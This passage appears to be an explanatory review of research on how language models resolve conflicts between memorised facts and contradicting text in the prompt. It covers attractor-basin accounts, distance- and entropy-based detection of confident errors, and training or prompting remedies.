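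Facts that change over time may be especially hard to correct, even though they are the ones for which a model most needs a document. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), a keynote lecture, reports that a fact's changeability predicts resistance to the supplied text better than its popularity does. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect when he measured change by the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry. But most of his questions concern stable facts, such as who directed a film, so frequent edits to an entry do not mean that the answer has changed.

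A user's message can also contradict what the model remembers. *It's Not a Lie If You Believe It*, an informal blog study, used a *Seinfeld* episode in which Jerry is embarrassed to admit that he watches a soap opera and takes a lie-detector test. George, the show's habitual liar, only gives him advice. When a message full of typing errors correctly described Jerry's embarrassment, Claude Opus 4.8 "corrected" Jerry to George in 19 of 30 runs, and Opus 5 did so in 2 of 30. When asked directly who took the test, Opus 4.8 was wrong only once in 180 attempts. The author built the study around a question that Opus 4.8 had already got wrong, so the rate of 19 in 30 does not apply to other facts.

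### Learned facts as attractors

*Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory* (Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete, 2026) proposes that each learned fact acts as an attractor for the model's internal vectors as it writes an answer. An attractor is a state that a system settles into from many starting points, as a marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl wherever it is released. Those starting points form the attractor's basin. Text in the prompt also pulls on the model's vectors, but only while it remains in the prompt. When the text contradicts a stored fact, it pulls the vectors away from that fact's basin. If the model never learned the fact, there is no basin for them to settle into.

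They tested this on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with 1,600 invented entities, such as E000836, each with its own five-digit code. They taught the model the codes through small sets of added weights attached to different parts of the model. In the main version, the training questions came in 53 wordings. They then measured whether the model could recall a stored code in any wording, and whether it could read a code from the prompt.

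| Where the researchers added weights | Recalls stored codes | Reads codes from the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, the part that chooses which tokens to read | 12% | 95% |
| Attention, the part that determines what to copy | 53% | 53% |
| MLP layers | 100% | 0% |

The first column fits the earlier evidence that MLP layers store facts. Liang and colleagues call the 0% in the second column "context deafness" and attribute it to the depth of the new basins. But this test used entities with no stored code, so no memory of the entity competed with the text. The model may have learned to ignore the prompt, because none of its training questions came with the answer.

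When the prompt gave a different code from the stored one, the model with the added MLP weights often produced neither. Its first digit matched the stored code about 77% of the time, but by the fifth digit it was close to chance. Its certainty hardly changed along the way. Liang and colleagues measured certainty by entropy:

$$H = -\sum_d p_d \log_2 p_d$$

Here $p_d$ is the probability of digit $d$. Entropy is 0 when the model is sure of one digit and about 3.3 when all ten are equally likely.

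They also measured how far the model's final vector was from the nearest "centre", the average vector for one learned entity across several wordings. In the account's terms, a short distance means the model is in a basin.

| Question | Correct | Average distance | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned code, familiar wording | 100% | 22.0 | 0.000 |
| Learned code, new wording | 100% | 34.9 | 0.000 |
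| Learned code, prompt gives another | 32% | 102.2 | 0.111 |
| Code never learned | 0% | 133.1 | 0.382 |

Both kinds of failure can look confident. A model has an entropy of 0.38 if it gives one digit a probability of 92.5% and another 7.5%. For about 13% of the unlearned codes, entropy was close to zero, as it is for correct answers. Distance separated learned from unlearned codes perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000, compared with 0.981 for entropy. To catch every invented code, a detector based on entropy would also have to reject 99.5% of the correct answers, while one based on distance would reject none.

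Distance was much less useful for detecting conflicts, with an AUROC below 0.75. In 96% of conflicts the nearest centre belonged to the entity in the question, so the model had apparently found the right entity. Liang and colleagues argue that the conflict develops over several digits, so measuring at the first digit is too early to detect it.

The additive account of recall can explain why a supplied answer sometimes beats a stored one, since the model gives whichever answer has the higher total. The attractor account also predicts how an answer changes as the model produces it, including how it can start with one code and end up matching neither. It suggests measuring how close the model is to anything it has learned, separately from its confidence in the next token. These additions are useful, but distances alone do not show that the vectors settle like a marble in a bowl. Adding noise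 to the input is a better test. With noise at 1% of the normal size of the input vectors, the model that had seen many wordings made errors about 6% of the time, compared with 91% for one that had seen a single wording.

### Does the distance measure work on real facts?

Liang and colleagues asked the original Qwen model, without added weights, 196 questions about capitals, official languages and continents. Distance again separated right from wrong answers perfectly, while entropy scored only 0.622, where 0.5 is chance. However, they had calculated the centres from the 149 questions that the model answered correctly, so every correct answer, but no wrong one, had a centre made from the same fact. When they used only centres from capitals, distance scored 0.171 on languages and 0.528 on continents.

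The invented codes have a similar built-in advantage, because only learned entities have centres. Even so, after training with a single wording, distance did no better than chance with 1,600 entities (0.434 for the MLP version). The perfect scores therefore depend on how the model learned the facts and on having the right centres. To use the method in practice, someone would already need to know which facts the model has learned, which is what the method is meant to detect.

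Broader evidence suggests that confident errors become more common in larger models. Liang and colleagues asked 12 open models trivia questions and counted a wrong answer as confident if its entropy was below 0.1. Confident errors made up 0.3% of the smallest Qwen2.5 model's errors and 21.2% of the 14-billion-parameter version's. The larger model made far fewer errors, but on a second set of questions, about 18% of all its answers were confident errors.

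They explain the trend by the gap between the scores of the two most likely tokens, which tends to widen as models grow. If $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average gap on wrong answers, the predicted share of confident errors is

$$C = e^{-c/\bar{\Delta}}$$

where $c$ is about 5.9. The larger Qwen model's gap of 3.01 on the trivia questions gives a prediction of 14%, so the formula captures the trend better than the exact figure. These errors also include facts that a model had learned but failed to recall, so they are not evidence about missing basins in particular.

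### Remedies, and the risk of believing a false document

Longpre and colleagues found that they could largely remove the problem they had measured by adding edited passages to the training data, with the substitute as the correct answer. These additions increased the number of training examples by about a quarter.

| Questions | Memorisation ratio, before | After | Accuracy on unedited passages, before | After |
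|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, used in training | 29.5% | 2.6% | 70.9% | 64.9% |
| New questions, familiar answers | 27.1% | 1.9% | 62.7% | 64.2% |
| New questions, unfamiliar answers | 1.5% | 0.0% | 32.9% | 40.0% |
| News questions | 9.3% | 0.6% | 21.4% | 25.8% |

Accuracy fell only on the questions from the training set, where memorised answers had helped. The gains on the other three sets suggest that the model had learned to rely more on the passage, not just to favour strange answers. Training on passages that more often contained the answer also made the model rely less on memory.

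Another method changes how the program chooses each token, but not the weights. *Enhancing Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models through Contrastive Decoding* (2024) reports that this improved results on passages edited the way Longpre and colleagues edited theirs.

A simpler remedy is to tell the model which source to use. In a smaller test, Jeripity Venkata told the five models to answer only from the document, and they accepted its false answer nearly every time. When he told them to use their own knowledge, they accepted it between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model. Instructions had much less effect with the invented codes. When Liang and colleagues told models trained on a single wording to rely on their own knowledge, the models still never answered with the stored code, probably because they could recall it only in the exact wording they had learned.

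The 71% figure is a reason to worry about the opposite failure, in which a model accepts a false document. All of Jeripity Venkata's documents were false, so Claude's 99.1% acceptance rate is good only if users want the document's answer whether or not it is true. He also cites Sun and colleagues (2025), who found that when the prompt contained a plausible false statement, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 89.2% to 33.7% on questions it should have answered from its own knowledge.

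It is sometimes useful for a model to keep its remembered answer instead of following the supplied text. When Longpre and colleagues replaced a date or number in a passage with a name, which made the passage absurd, T5 kept the original answer at least 83% of the time on familiar questions. Training a model to always follow the passage could remove this protection.

A report that Spain are world champions and a claim that London is the capital of Poland both contradict the memory of a model trained before the 2026 World Cup final. A model that always follows the text will be right about Spain but wrong about Poland, and one that always relies on its memory will do the reverse. To show that a remedy works, researchers would have to test it on both true updates and false claims, and give the model some evidence of which documents are reliable.
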